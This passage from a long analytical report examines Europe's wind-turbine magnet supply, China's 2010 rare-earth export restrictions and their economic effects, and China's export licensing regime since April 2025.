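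That estimate is plausible. Hieke and Geller put the cost of a European magnet at 20 to 30% above its Chinese equivalent. An estimate by the Rare Earth Industry Association implies about 750 kg of magnets per megawatt offshore, so a 15 MW direct-drive turbine needs about 11 tonnes. (Magnets weigh much more than the rare earths in them because they are mostly iron.) At the National Engineering Policy Centre's price of £85 a kilogram, those magnets cost about £950,000, and European ones would cost £190,000 to £290,000 more. If the turbine is again a third of the project's cost, that adds about 2% to the turbine's price. But Siemens Gamesa had lost a lot of money on faulty turbines and was trying to break even by 2026, so even 2% was hard to cover unless customers or governments paid for it.

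In 2023 the company also agreed to buy 200 tonnes a year of magnet materials from Arafura Rare Earths of Australia. At 220 kg per megawatt, this would supply about 900 MW of direct-drive turbines a year, roughly one large offshore wind farm.

On 24 June 2025, Siemens Gamesa signed a magnet supply agreement with the Japanese electronics company TDK, witnessed by Japan's industry ministry (METI). METI's *Signing Ceremony Held for an MOU for Collaboration Between Companies* (2025) describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which records an intention to work together and is not an order. The same week, Siemens Gamesa's chief operating officer, Carina Brehm, said the company was also talking to Chinese magnet makers about building factories in Europe. A Chinese ban on magnet exports would not apply to magnets made in those factories, but the factories would still need metal, and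 dysprosium and terbium would usually require a Chinese licence.

### The industry's roadmap

In October 2024 Europe's turbine makers met at the German economy ministry and agreed to draw up a plan for reducing their dependence on Chinese magnets. They published it in August 2025 as VDMA Power Systems and WindEurope's *Resilience Roadmap for Permanent Magnets drawn up by the European Wind Industry* (2025). It sets targets for the share of magnets, and of the rare earths in them, that should come from "resilient" sources, meaning suppliers outside the dominant country. Recycled magnets also count toward the targets.

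| Year | Magnets | Rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 15% | 5% |
| 2030 | 30% | 35% |
| 2035 | 50% | 35% |

The target for rare earths stays at 35% after 2030, while the target for magnets rises to 50%. Manufacturers could therefore meet both in 2035 with some magnets made in Japan or Europe from Chinese metal. The 35% matches the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, which aims for no single outside country to supply more than 65% of the EU's consumption of a raw material by 2030, as WindEurope's *Europe making some progress in securing critical raw materials for clean tech* explains.

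Under the industry's own deadlines, manufacturers were to sign memoranda of understanding by mid-2025, sign supply contracts by the end of 2026, and take delivery of the first magnets by the end of 2028, in time for wind farms that start up in 2029. Those first wind farms will be on land. The industry does not expect offshore projects, whose turbines depend most on China, to use the new magnets until after 2030.

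Less than a month before the contract deadline, no turbine maker appears to have announced a magnet contract of this kind. Siemens Gamesa's memorandum with TDK met the first deadline but did not commit either company to buy or sell anything.

Uncertain demand is one likely reason. The EU is about 40 GW behind its 2030 target of 120 GW of offshore wind, according to Adamas Intelligence, and Siemens Gamesa has warned that it may have to shrink its factories from 2028, the year the first new magnets are due. A magnet maker would be reluctant to build a plant for such a customer. The German government's Raw Materials Fund does not solve this, because it invests only in projects that already have a contract of at least five years with an industrial buyer in the EU.

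Governments can create demand for magnets from new plants through the auctions in which developers compete for wind projects. Under the EU's Net-Zero Industry Act, member states are supposed to include resilience criteria in these auctions from 2026. They can make resilience a condition of entry (pre-qualification), which excludes developers who fail to meet it, or an award criterion, which gives extra points to those who do. The industry asked for an award criterion at first, with conditions of entry from 2030 at the earliest and a review of that date in 2028. An award criterion lets developers with Chinese magnets keep bidding and win on price, so it will create little demand for new magnet plants if governments give resilience few points. But a strict condition of entry this year would have excluded nearly every offshore project.

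The EU also lacks the data to check its progress. Tapoglou and colleagues calculate that European factories could supply 81% of the turbine housings and 62% of the blades that the EU needs each year to reach its 2030 target. They list permanent magnets as a key component but have no figures for the capacity to make them.

### Magnets from old turbines

Recyclers currently recover only about 1% of the rare earths in permanent magnets, according to *Material streams from wind energy decommissioning to 2050* (Mc Govern, Tapoglou and Georgakaki, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that recyclers could recover 75% from turbines if they collected 90% of the magnets, removed 90% of those intact and recovered 92% of the material. At present, recycling usually costs more than importing new material. REEPRODUCE (2026), a European recycling project, still describes the EU's recycling of products with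 rare earths as minimal.

There is not much to recycle yet either. Mc Govern and colleagues expect the EU's retired turbines to contain 13 tonnes of neodymium in 2030 and 321 tonnes in 2050. Recovering 75% of it would provide enough for three or four 15 MW direct-drive turbines in 2030 and about 1.3 GW of turbines in 2050, less than Europe built offshore in 2025. The actual amounts could be higher, because these forecasts leave out turbines installed after 2023 and older ones replaced early with bigger models.

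The National Engineering Policy Centre is more optimistic about Britain, which has built offshore wind early and fast. It expects retired turbines to yield about 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year from 2038, enough for around a million electric car motors. That forecast is probably too high and too early. The Centre assumes 1,000 kg of magnets per megawatt, a third more than the Rare Earth Industry Association's estimate and several times what a geared turbine needs. It also assumes that turbines last 15 to 25 years. Mc Govern and colleagues studied more than 50,000 European wind projects and estimated a median life of about 37 years at sea. That estimate is uncertain because few offshore wind farms are old enough to have closed. If it is right, a typical offshore turbine built in 2015 would stand until about 2052.

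The Centre suggests reusing the magnets without breaking them down. Workers would heat the blocks to 200°C to weaken their magnetism temporarily, cut them into smaller pieces and remagnetise them. One 1.85 kg block would yield 108 magnets for a car motor, with 0.3 kg of waste. The Centre estimates the cost at about £25 a kilogram, against £85 to £100 for new magnets. However, it calls the process speculative, and no standards exist for testing the product.

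Other companies plan to dissolve old magnets and separate the metals, which costs more but produces oxides that any magnet maker can use. Vattenfall, the Swedish power company, has chosen the French firm Caremag as one of its recycling partners. Caremag plans to recycle 2,000 tonnes of magnets, about the amount in 2,700 MW of direct-drive turbines, at a plant in Lacq, in south-western France.

Both methods require removing the magnets. Manufacturers bolt some magnets to the rotor but glue others with epoxy, which makes them harder to remove. Owners may also sell recovered magnets abroad if foreign buyers offer more. The Centre suggests that Britain consider restricting exports, and the EU is already looking at restrictions of its own.

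## What happened after China cut rare-earth exports in 2010?

China restricted rare-earth exports twice in 2010. In July it cut the export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, which affected all foreign buyers. In September, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, Chinese customs offices held back shipments to Japan. Prices of individual rare earths rose 10 to 45 times. Manufacturers abroad learned to use less, and a few new producers started up. In 2015 China dropped the quotas, and the main American producer went bankrupt because rare-earth prices had fallen too low.

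### The trawler and the missing shipments

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese Coast Guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. China suspended official exchanges, discouraged tourists from visiting Japan and detained four Japanese citizens. From 21 September Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September, and a few days later Chinese customs offices began to clear some cargoes. According to *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, delays lasted until mid-November and also affected some shipments to the United States and Europe.

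China denied that it had imposed an embargo. Its commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. The political scientist Iain Johnston later questioned whether there had been an embargo, because Japanese customs data from individual ports showed no obvious pattern. Other sceptics blame the July quota cut for the shortage.

Wang and colleagues, of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, make a good case against the sceptics. When the Japanese government surveyed companies in late September, all 31 that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. Traders had not expected producers to use up their quotas before late October, yet even producers with plenty of quota left stopped shipping. In 2012 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, more or less admitted that China had halted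 exports. The customs data are a weak objection, because monthly totals mix cheap rare earths with expensive ones and can hide a gap of a few weeks. The trade is also so small that one small ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could have met a large part of Japan's normal demand.

The embargo was probably real, but it is hard to tell how well it worked. Japan freed the captain four days after shipments stopped, too soon for many factories to have run out of material. If the embargo influenced that decision, it did so through fear of a shortage, and China was also applying other kinds of pressure. China gained nothing in the dispute over the islands.

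### Quotas, prices and the WTO case

China had set export quotas for rare earths since 1999 and had lowered them every year since 2005. Officials said they wanted to stop illegal mining and pollution, but they also wanted more of the factories that use rare earths, such as magnet plants, to be in China. After the trawler incident, China raised export tariffs on some rare earths in January 2011, and by May it had increased mining taxes and extended the quotas to alloys of rare earths and iron.

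World supply of rare earths fell by about 30,000 tonnes, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), a working paper last revised in March 2026. Terbium and europium became about 10 times as expensive, and cerium 45 times. By comparison, the 1974 oil shock made oil about four times as expensive. Cerium is normally one of the cheapest rare earths. Its price probably rose the most because the quota limited exports by weight, which gave exporters a reason to ship more valuable elements such as terbium instead.

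Prices peaked in the second half of 2011 and then fell for several years. In March 2012 the United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible natural resource, which WTO rules allow. The panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy and ruled against China in 2014. China replaced the quotas with export licences in 2015, more than three years after prices had peaked, so the ruling did little for companies that had needed rare earths in 2011. China used export licences again in April 2025.

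### The argument that the market won

In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded that China's near-monopoly had given it surprisingly little power. Investors were already building new supply when the crisis began. The Malaysian government had approved a refinery for the Australian company Lynas in 2007, and Molycorp had taken over the Mountain Pass mine in California in 2009. Chinese producers also found ways around the quotas. Gholz put smuggling at 15 to 30% of official output, and some exporters legally shipped lightly processed alloys that the quotas did not cover, which is presumably why China added iron alloys to the quotas in 2011. Because prices were high, users who could manage with less bought less.

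In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) use this episode to argue that the damage from sanctions depends on how concentrated the sellers and buyers are and how easily the target can do without the product. If a seller boycotts one of many buyers, the others can buy more from that seller and leave supplies from elsewhere to the target, as happened with oil after the 1973 Arab embargo. Japan had little hope of this because China was almost the only seller of rare earths and Japan was a very large buyer. Gholz and Hughes therefore treat the episode as one in which conditions were most favorable to sanctions, and they find that Japan still escaped most of the harm.

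Stocks did not end the shortage because companies that held rare earths were afraid to use them without knowing when more would arrive. Many tried to buy extra, which can make a shortage worse if everyone does it at once. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had stored about a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, which it could recycle once prices were high enough. Its customers asked it to build up two years' supply instead.

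Japan defended itself mainly by using fewer rare earths and buying them elsewhere. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, studied this response with a vector error correction model, which estimates how quickly quantities that move together over the long run, such as trade and prices, return to their usual relationship after a shock. This let her separate the effect of the embargo from that of China's existing quotas and pricing. She concludes that the embargo demonstrated China's leverage but also worked against China by driving Japan to find other suppliers and strengthen its ties with China's neighbours.

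Japanese companies signed deals in Kazakhstan and Vietnam, and within two weeks of the embargo the government was negotiating over mines in Mongolia. Most of this effort did not reduce Japan's dependence on China for dysprosium and terbium, which is the dependence that matters most today. Japan's projects with Australia cover only light rare earths (East Asian Institute, Singapore, 2025), which were always easier to find outside China.

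Savings are harder to measure. Accounts of the episode sometimes say Japan cut its demand for rare earths by 30%, but that figure resembles a target. In February 2011 the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun*, a business newspaper that Vekasi cites, reported that 110 companies would share in 100 billion yen of investment meant to cut imports by about a third. Still, a Japanese researcher reported in 2013 that nearly all the projects to reduce rare-earth use were producing results, and a year later the industry's trade association said that demand for some of the metals had not recovered even though the crisis was over. Not all of the savings were a response to China. Demand for yttrium, for instance, fell partly because LEDs were replacing fluorescent lamps anyway.

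### Patents and exports

Alfaro and colleagues set out to test whether manufacturers elsewhere adapted in the same way. They began by estimating how exposed each industry was:

exposure = sum over rare earths of (dollars of the metal needed per dollar of final sales) × (difficulty of replacing it)

The first term includes indirect purchases, such as the neodymium in a motor that a carmaker buys. The second is a score from 0 (perfect substitutes exist) to 100 (no substitutes exist), based on expert judgements of the technology available in 2008. Dysprosium scores highest among the rare earths and samarium lowest.

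They then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to classify each by industry and by whether the invention made better use of rare earths or helped to replace them. One Korean company, Daesung Electric, patented a position sensor without rare-earth magnets and gave the recent price increase as its reason. Other patents have less to do with scarcity, such as a neodymium-catalysed rubber for golf balls, which is the paper's own example of an invention that improves the use of rare earths.

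The statistical method, difference-in-differences, compares the change after 2010 in more exposed industries with the change in less exposed ones, which removes anything that affected both equally. Patents and exports in the two groups had followed similar paths until 2010. Afterwards, outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average obtained 7.4% more rare-earth patents. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster between 2010 and 2018, or about 3% over the nine years, mostly from selling more goods rather than charging higher prices.

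The evidence that the price increase caused the inventions is fairly strong, although subsidies for electric cars and wind turbines could have produced the same pattern. Alfaro and colleagues control for subsidies, foreign demand and the total number of patents in each industry. They also point out that the surge in patents faded after 2015, when rare earths were cheap again but the green industries were still growing. Exposed industries inside China, which had plenty of rare earths, showed no comparable growth in patents.

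The export result is weaker. The effect was large in Japan and smaller in Europe, and in the United States it could easily have been zero. The exposure measure also leaves out terbium, and the industry most exposed per dollar of sales is battery making, which does not use magnets. Battery makers needed $6.93 of rare earths for every $1,000 of final sales, all of it lanthanum, compared with $0.53 for turbine makers. Lithium-ion batteries can replace those that contain lanthanum, but a motor that runs hot has no such easy substitute. The difficulty score accounts for some of this difference, and other measures of exposure give similar results, but the average across all industries may still be too optimistic for magnets.

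### Why adaptation makes the losses small

The comparison between industries cannot show whether the world outside China lost or gained overall, since every industry might have lost and the exposed ones merely lost less. Alfaro and colleagues therefore built a model of world trade in which each industry combines rare earths with labour:

V = [γR^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−γ)L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

V is the industry's value added, R is its rare-earth inputs, L is its skill-adjusted labour, and γ measures how much it depends on rare earths. The important number is ε, the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the industry cuts its use of rare earths relative to labour when the price of rare earths relative to labour rises by 1%.

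The estimated ε for cars and other transport equipment is 0.774. If the price of rare earths triples relative to wages, the industry's use of them per unit of labour falls to 3^(−0.774) = 0.427 of its previous level. Its spending on rare earths relative to its wage bill still rises by 28%, because 3 × 0.427 = 1.28.

When carmakers spend more on rare earths, finding ways to use them better becomes more profitable. In the model, the ratio of inventions that improve the use of rare earths to those that save labour rises in proportion to relative spending on the two inputs. In textiles, ε is 1.389, so spending on rare earths falls when their price rises, and inventors turn to saving labour. In the simulation, innovation shifts about 19% towards rare earths in transport equipment and 12% away from them in textiles.

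Alfaro and colleagues model China's restrictions as an export tax that makes foreigners pay three times the Chinese price, roughly the average gap from 2010 to 2012. They run the model once with technology held fixed and once with inventors free to respond.

| Effect of the export tax | Technology fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP outside China | −0.041% to −0.076% | −0.013% to −0.029% |
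| GDP in China | about +0.15% | +0.056% |
| Consumption in Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Consumption in Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| Consumption in the United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |

If foreign manufacturers can't change their technology, they have to keep buying almost as much rare earth as before at the higher price, while their Chinese competitors pay a third of it. Production moves to China, which also collects the tax. If manufacturers can adapt, they need less rare earth for each car, so world demand falls and China can extract less from its customers.

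The losses with fixed technology are about three times as large, but still small. In a $20 trillion economy, 0.076% is about $15 billion a year. The IEA's estimate of $6.5 trillion at risk from full Chinese controls is much higher mainly because it includes the output of factories that cannot get rare earths at all. In the model, everyone can buy them at a price, so it is a better guide to the quotas than to an embargo.

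The model also doesn't predict whether adaptation takes one year or eight, and it leaves out companies that have to close in the meantime. Its estimate of small losses depends on how accurately GPT-4 sorted the patents, because the strength of the inventors' response comes from the patent results. On the other hand, the model probably exaggerates the damage because it treats China as the only supplier and ignores the possibility of new mines.

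The model by Alfaro and colleagues also suggests that China did better by taxing exports than it would have by simply producing less. When they simulate a 20% supply cut without a tax, China loses too, because users everywhere economise and the higher price does not make up for the lost sales.

### What happened to the rival producers

Companies that had bet on high rare-earth prices did badly. Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass but went bankrupt in 2015, and the mine closed again. MP Materials restarted it in 2018, with the Chinese rare-earth company Leshan Shenghe as a minority shareholder without voting rights. Lynas began producing light rare earths in Malaysia in 2013 and survived largely because Japanese investors supported it through years of low prices.

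Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall in prices mostly to China relaxing its restrictions, and partly to new producers and users who needed less. But prices had been falling since late 2011, and the quotas lasted until 2015. Lower use of rare earths, smuggling and the end of panic buying probably explain much of the early fall, as Gholz would expect. Japanese manufacturers that cut their use protected themselves, but they also shrank the market that new producers such as Lynas and Molycorp had been counting on.

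China may have helped keep prices low. The research firm Rhodium Group argues that Beijing used its control of raw materials and its ability to push down prices to win more of the market for magnets and other finished products. Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* does not rule out deliberate undercutting but notes that China's planning system tends to build too much capacity anyway. Both affect competitors in much the same way, but a government that habitually overbuilds will be harder to deter than one that times its price cuts to ruin a new mine.

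The biggest change was in magnets. The quotas covered raw materials but not finished magnets, so foreign companies could avoid them by making or buying magnets in China. Japanese users of rare earths were already setting up plants there in 2011, and in 2013 TDK formed a joint venture to make magnets in China. By 2024 China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets. The loophole may also help explain how exposed industries abroad could increase their exports during a rare-earth shortage, since many of them could buy finished magnets from China. Their dependence had shifted from Chinese oxide to Chinese magnets, which are harder to replace.

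Gholz's argument also depended on Beijing not fully controlling the industry. In 2014 he thought the government had failed to consolidate it, but only two state-owned groups now remain. AFPC-USA's *Learning Takeaways*, a summary of a talk on rare earths, dates the start of this "massive industry consolidation" to 2010–2015. With fewer producers to watch, China can probably stop more of the smuggling that weakened the 2010 export cuts.

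Gholz still argued in 2019 that the industry could withstand a trade war with China, and he does not appear to have withdrawn the argument since China's new controls of 2025. The Hill's *China is overplaying its hand on rare earth materials* (2025) also makes this argument, contending that the market is small, that innovation is closing the gap, and that allied countries are building alternative supply chains faster than many people realise. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), which published Gholz's report, now describes China's control of critical minerals as a long-standing "gaping vulnerability".

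The two sides disagree partly because they consider different time spans. Gholz was right about the first five years, when Japan's factories kept running and prices came down. Over fifteen years, however, the low prices he welcomed left few producers outside China able to replace its supply. A government aware of this might prefer short restrictions, which frighten customers but don't keep prices high long enough to pay for a competitor's refinery. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) uses game theory to argue that China may favour only temporary restrictions.

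## What have China's export controls done since April 2025?

In April 2025 China began requiring a government licence for exports of seven rare earths and of the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier, and some car plants abroad soon stopped production. Exports recovered by July and reached a record in the first half of 2026. But the licence requirement remains in force, and China now uses it to hold back supplies from particular countries and companies.

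### How an exporter gets a licence

China treats the seven metals as dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The licensing procedure comes from the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in September 2024. It took effect that December, four months before the first rare-earth licences.

Exporters first have to work out whether their product needs a licence. *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), lists the seven metals, their oxides, other compounds and many of their alloys. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets and any NdFeB magnet that contains dysprosium or terbium. Companies that are unsure can send the ministry their product's specifications and ask.

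The exporter then collects identity documents for its managers, a copy of the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and proof of who will use the goods and for what. For that proof, the importer fills in an end-user certificate, writes an introduction to itself and the end user, and sends the original certificate to China, according to Advanced Magnets' *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items*, a supplier's guide. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without the ministry's permission. The ministry can also ask for a certificate from the end user's government.

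The file goes to the commerce department of the exporter's province, which checks that it is complete and forwards it to the ministry within two working days. The ministry then has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. A decision can take longer, because the count starts only when the ministry accepts the application and excludes time spent on expert opinions or on visits to the exporter or end user. No deadline applies to cases that must go to the State Council or the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

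The usual export licence is valid for up to a year and covers one shipment of one item to one end user, so a factory with monthly deliveries needs twelve a year. After each shipment, the exporter reports the arrival, installation and use of the goods. If the end user changes, the exporter has to stop exporting and apply for a new licence.

General licences remove much of this repetition by allowing many shipments to one or more end users for up to three years. To qualify, an exporter needs an internal compliance system, a record of past exports and fairly stable customers. China issued the first ones on 2 December 2025, eight months after the controls began. They went to at least three magnet makers, JL Mag, Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan, and each covered individual customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues first batch of general rare earth export licenses to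 magnet makers*. Ford said its Chinese supplier was among the first recipients, according to Caixin Global's *China eases rare earth curbs with first export licenses* (2025).

Washington had described a broader arrangement. According to the American account quoted in *China suspends export controls*, a briefing by the law firm Pillsbury, China would issue general licences for the benefit of American users and their suppliers around the world. Under Beijing's version, the ministry decides customer by customer who gets easier treatment, and it can revoke a general licence if the exporter breaks the rules.

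### The sequence of controls

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for magnets containing the listed metals |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, for processing equipment, and for some foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths |
| 7 November 2025 | Suspension of the October measures for a year |
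| January 2026 | Tighter controls on dual-use goods going to Japan |
| June and July 2026 | Bans on dual-use exports to ten American and 14 EU organisations |
| 9 November 2026 | Extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027 |

Each of the October measures would have closed a way around the April ones. The IEA noted that many magnet makers had been trying since April to replace dysprosium and terbium with holmium, one of the five metals added in October. The equipment controls would have slowed companies trying to build refineries and magnet plants outside China.

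The rule on foreign-made goods would have stopped Chinese dysprosium from reaching restricted buyers inside another country's products. Its threshold was only 0.1% of a product's value. For a $500 component, that is 50 cents' worth, or about a quarter of a gram of dysprosium oxide at North American prices. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would also have required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration of the percentage, and the ministry would in principle have refused all military users. The notice singled out advanced chip production for case-by-case review.

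Most of this never took effect. The added metals and equipment were due to come under control on 8 November 2025, and the foreign-made goods on 1 December. On 7 November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the whole package until 10 November 2026 (Chen and Woo, 2025, *China announces one year suspension of expanded rare earth export controls*). Washington paused some of its own restrictions in return.

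The November 2026 extension lasts only two months, and the ministry did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

The April licensing requirement does not depend on these talks. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter published on 1 December, confirms that it is still in force. It has no expiry date because the ministry added the seven metals to its permanent control list, whereas temporary controls can last at most two years before a review. If the truce ends in January, the October measures would return in addition to the licences that buyers already need.

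Beijing has kept punishing individual companies despite the truce. On 22 June 2026, Beijing barred dual-use exports to ten American organisations, including MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth. Two weeks earlier, Washington had added to its list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. In *China Hits Back*, the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market calls Beijing's move largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but expects it to raise costs and cause delays at American rare-earth projects. That seems right, since a new magnet plant needs dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of both.

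In July Beijing did the same to 14 organisations in the European Union, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The EU had added 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies to its Russia sanctions the day before, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

### The disruption of 2025

China exported 58,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2024, or about 4,800 tonnes a month. In May 2025 it exported 1,238 tonnes, the lowest monthly total since February 2020, according to customs data reported by GDN Online. The table shows the other months, and some of its figures are calculated from percentage changes in news reports.

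| Month | Magnet exports (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2024 | 4,830 |
| April 2025 | 2,630 |
| May 2025 | 1,240 |
| June 2025 | 3,190 |
| July 2025 | 5,580 |
| June 2026 | 5,650 |
| July 2026 | 5,375 |

From April to June 2025, exports were about 7,400 tonnes below the 2024 pace, a shortfall of nearly seven weeks' worth, or 13% of a year's exports. The June figures come from Sputnik's *日媒：中国对日稀土磁体出口持续低迷，6月仅128吨* (2026), a summary of Japanese press reports by the Russian state news agency, and the July figures come from Sputnik's *中国7月对日稀土磁体出口减半* (2026).

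Exports fell further in May than in April, partly because April included a few days before the controls began. Another reason, according to SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in May 2025* (2025), is that all rare-earth magnets share one customs code, whether or not they contain dysprosium or terbium. Customs officers who doubted a declaration could hold the goods until they had an answer, so the controls also delayed magnets that did not need a licence.

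The total tonnage of China's rare-earth exports, which excludes magnets, rose 23% in May to its highest level in a year, according to The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025). It rose because the controls left many products unrestricted, so total tonnage did not reveal the effect of the controls.

By early June, several European car-parts plants had stopped production, and European semiconductor companies were warning that they were weeks away from stopping too. Carmakers in the United States and elsewhere also cut output or closed plants for a time. The first stoppages came within about two months of the controls, so some factories evidently held very small stocks.

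The ministry could have caused this without refusing any licences. If it accepted an application on 7 April, the first working day after the announcement, it could have taken until the second week of June to decide and still met its deadline. Beijing may have intended the delay, but a ministry handling so much new paperwork could have caused much of it by accident.

American buyers suffered most. China shipped them 46 tonnes of magnets in May 2025 and 619 tonnes in July, after agreeing to normalise exports as part of a trade truce (Bloomberg Government, *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce*, 2025). Shipments have not grown since. In August 2026 they were 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026).

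### Prices after the recovery

Prices took longer to recover than volumes. The IEA found that even after trade had picked up, some controlled rare earths cost up to six times as much in Europe as in China. Magnets from outside China also sold at what the IEA calls a significant premium, though it gives no figure. Hieke and Geller estimated the premium for European magnets at 20 to 30%.

In the first half of 2026, the tonnage of China's exports of rare-earth ore and metals fell 6.4%, but their value rose 61.1% to $308 million (ANI, *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026*, 2026). The average price therefore rose about 72%, from $5.90 to $10.10 a kilogram, though some of that could reflect a shift towards more valuable metals.

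A price gap this large matters much more to a magnet maker than to a carmaker. Suppose a magnet contains 3% dysprosium, and dysprosium oxide costs $2,100 a kilogram in North America and a sixth of that in China. The dysprosium in a kilogram of magnets then costs about $72 in North America and $12 in China. An electric car with 3 kg of magnets would cost $180 more to build, which few buyers would notice. But a magnet factory outside China would pay an extra $60 for every kilogram of magnets, and the National Engineering Policy Centre puts the price of new magnets at only £85 to £100 a kilogram. Unless customers will pay extra for security, the companies that are supposed to replace Chinese supply must absorb the extra cost that the controls impose.

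### Pressure on Japan

China's magnet exports reached record levels in the first half of 2026, but the market depends increasingly on Beijing's discretion, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*. Magnets flowed freely to most countries, while China held them back from the United States and, since January, from Japan.

The restrictions on Japan followed remarks about Taiwan by its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Until February 2026 China shipped Japan more than 200 tonnes of magnets a month. Monthly shipments fell to about 180 tonnes in March and April and just over 120 in May. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* reported that July shipments were 111 tonnes, 52.2% less than a year earlier, while China's magnet exports worldwide fell by only 3.6%.

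Japan buys magnets from China and also makes its own, but its magnet makers need Chinese materials. In August 2026 magnet shipments recovered to about 212 tonnes, while China's exports of rare-earth compounds to Japan were 48% lower than a year earlier and those of rare-earth metals were 11.2% lower, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

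People in the industry told Japanese reporters that licences for magnets containing dysprosium had become extremely hard to get, and that Beijing might grant one only when a car factory or similar plant was about to stop. If they are right, officials are trying to keep Japanese industry short of magnets without closing it down. This would put steady pressure on Tokyo and avoid headlines about plant closures. The evidence is thin, because the remarks were anonymous and Sputnik reported them second-hand, but the trade figures are consistent with them.

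### What the $6.5 trillion measures

The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China would be at risk if Beijing applied all its rare-earth controls in full, including the October measures. Cars account for more than $3 trillion, followed by electronics and then aircraft, trucks and trains. The United States and Europe would each have more than $1.5 trillion at risk.

The estimate covers whole products, so a $40,000 car presumably counts as $40,000, although its rare earths cost a tiny fraction of that. The whole sum would be lost only if Beijing refused every licence for a year and manufacturers had no stocks, could not redesign their products, and could not make up lost sales later. Even then, income would fall by less than sales, because a carmaker that builds fewer cars also buys less steel and glass.

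In 2025, a shortfall in magnet deliveries equal to 13% of a year's exports caused temporary stoppages at some carmakers and their suppliers. If production fell in proportion to magnet deliveries, a rough calculation suggests the shortfall would have cut output by more than $800 billion, a serious recession in manufacturing. Stocks and late deliveries evidently absorbed most of the shock.

The IEA's wording is partly responsible for the confusion, because in places it also calls the $6.5 trillion a "potential economic cost" and refers to "potential direct losses". The estimate leaves out services that rely on the affected products, so it could understate the damage in that respect. It is best used to show how many industries have reason to fear a cut-off, and it is a poor guide to what a cut-off of two or three months would cost.

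### Why Beijing could enforce these controls

In 2010, smuggling and gaps in the quotas weakened China's export cuts. By 2025, Beijing had better laws, fewer producers to watch, and much more information about customers.

The legal change began with the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020; English text from the official newspaper China Daily), which underlies the licences. The 2024 regulation then replaced four separate sets of rules, on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods, with a single system. Beijing can now restrict exports openly on national security grounds. This also helps it at the World Trade Organization, where it lost the quota case, because the organisation's security exception gives governments more room to restrict trade.

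The new rules also close old loopholes. The April list includes alloys, powders and finished magnets, and the regulation punishes exporters who modify or disassemble goods to avoid needing a licence. Shipping companies, customs brokers, online marketplaces and banks may not assist an illegal export and must report any they discover. In serious cases, those that fail to report face fines of up to 500,000 yuan, about $74,000. Anyone who helps an exporter evade the rules can lose the proceeds and be fined up to five times that amount.

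According to Pillsbury, the April rule does not require licences for electronic components and products made from controlled magnets. Foreign companies can therefore still obtain some of these magnets by buying Chinese-made parts, much as they bought finished magnets after 2010. The October rule would have covered parts and components too.

Consolidation probably helped China control raw materials more than magnets. Only two groups hold mining quotas, and a national tracking system has been in place since 2025, so illegal miners and refiners have fewer ways to sell their output. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) cites experts who describe a continuing effort to tighten oversight along the whole supply chain. But magnet makers do not need mining quotas, so licences and customs checks better explain the collapse in magnet exports.

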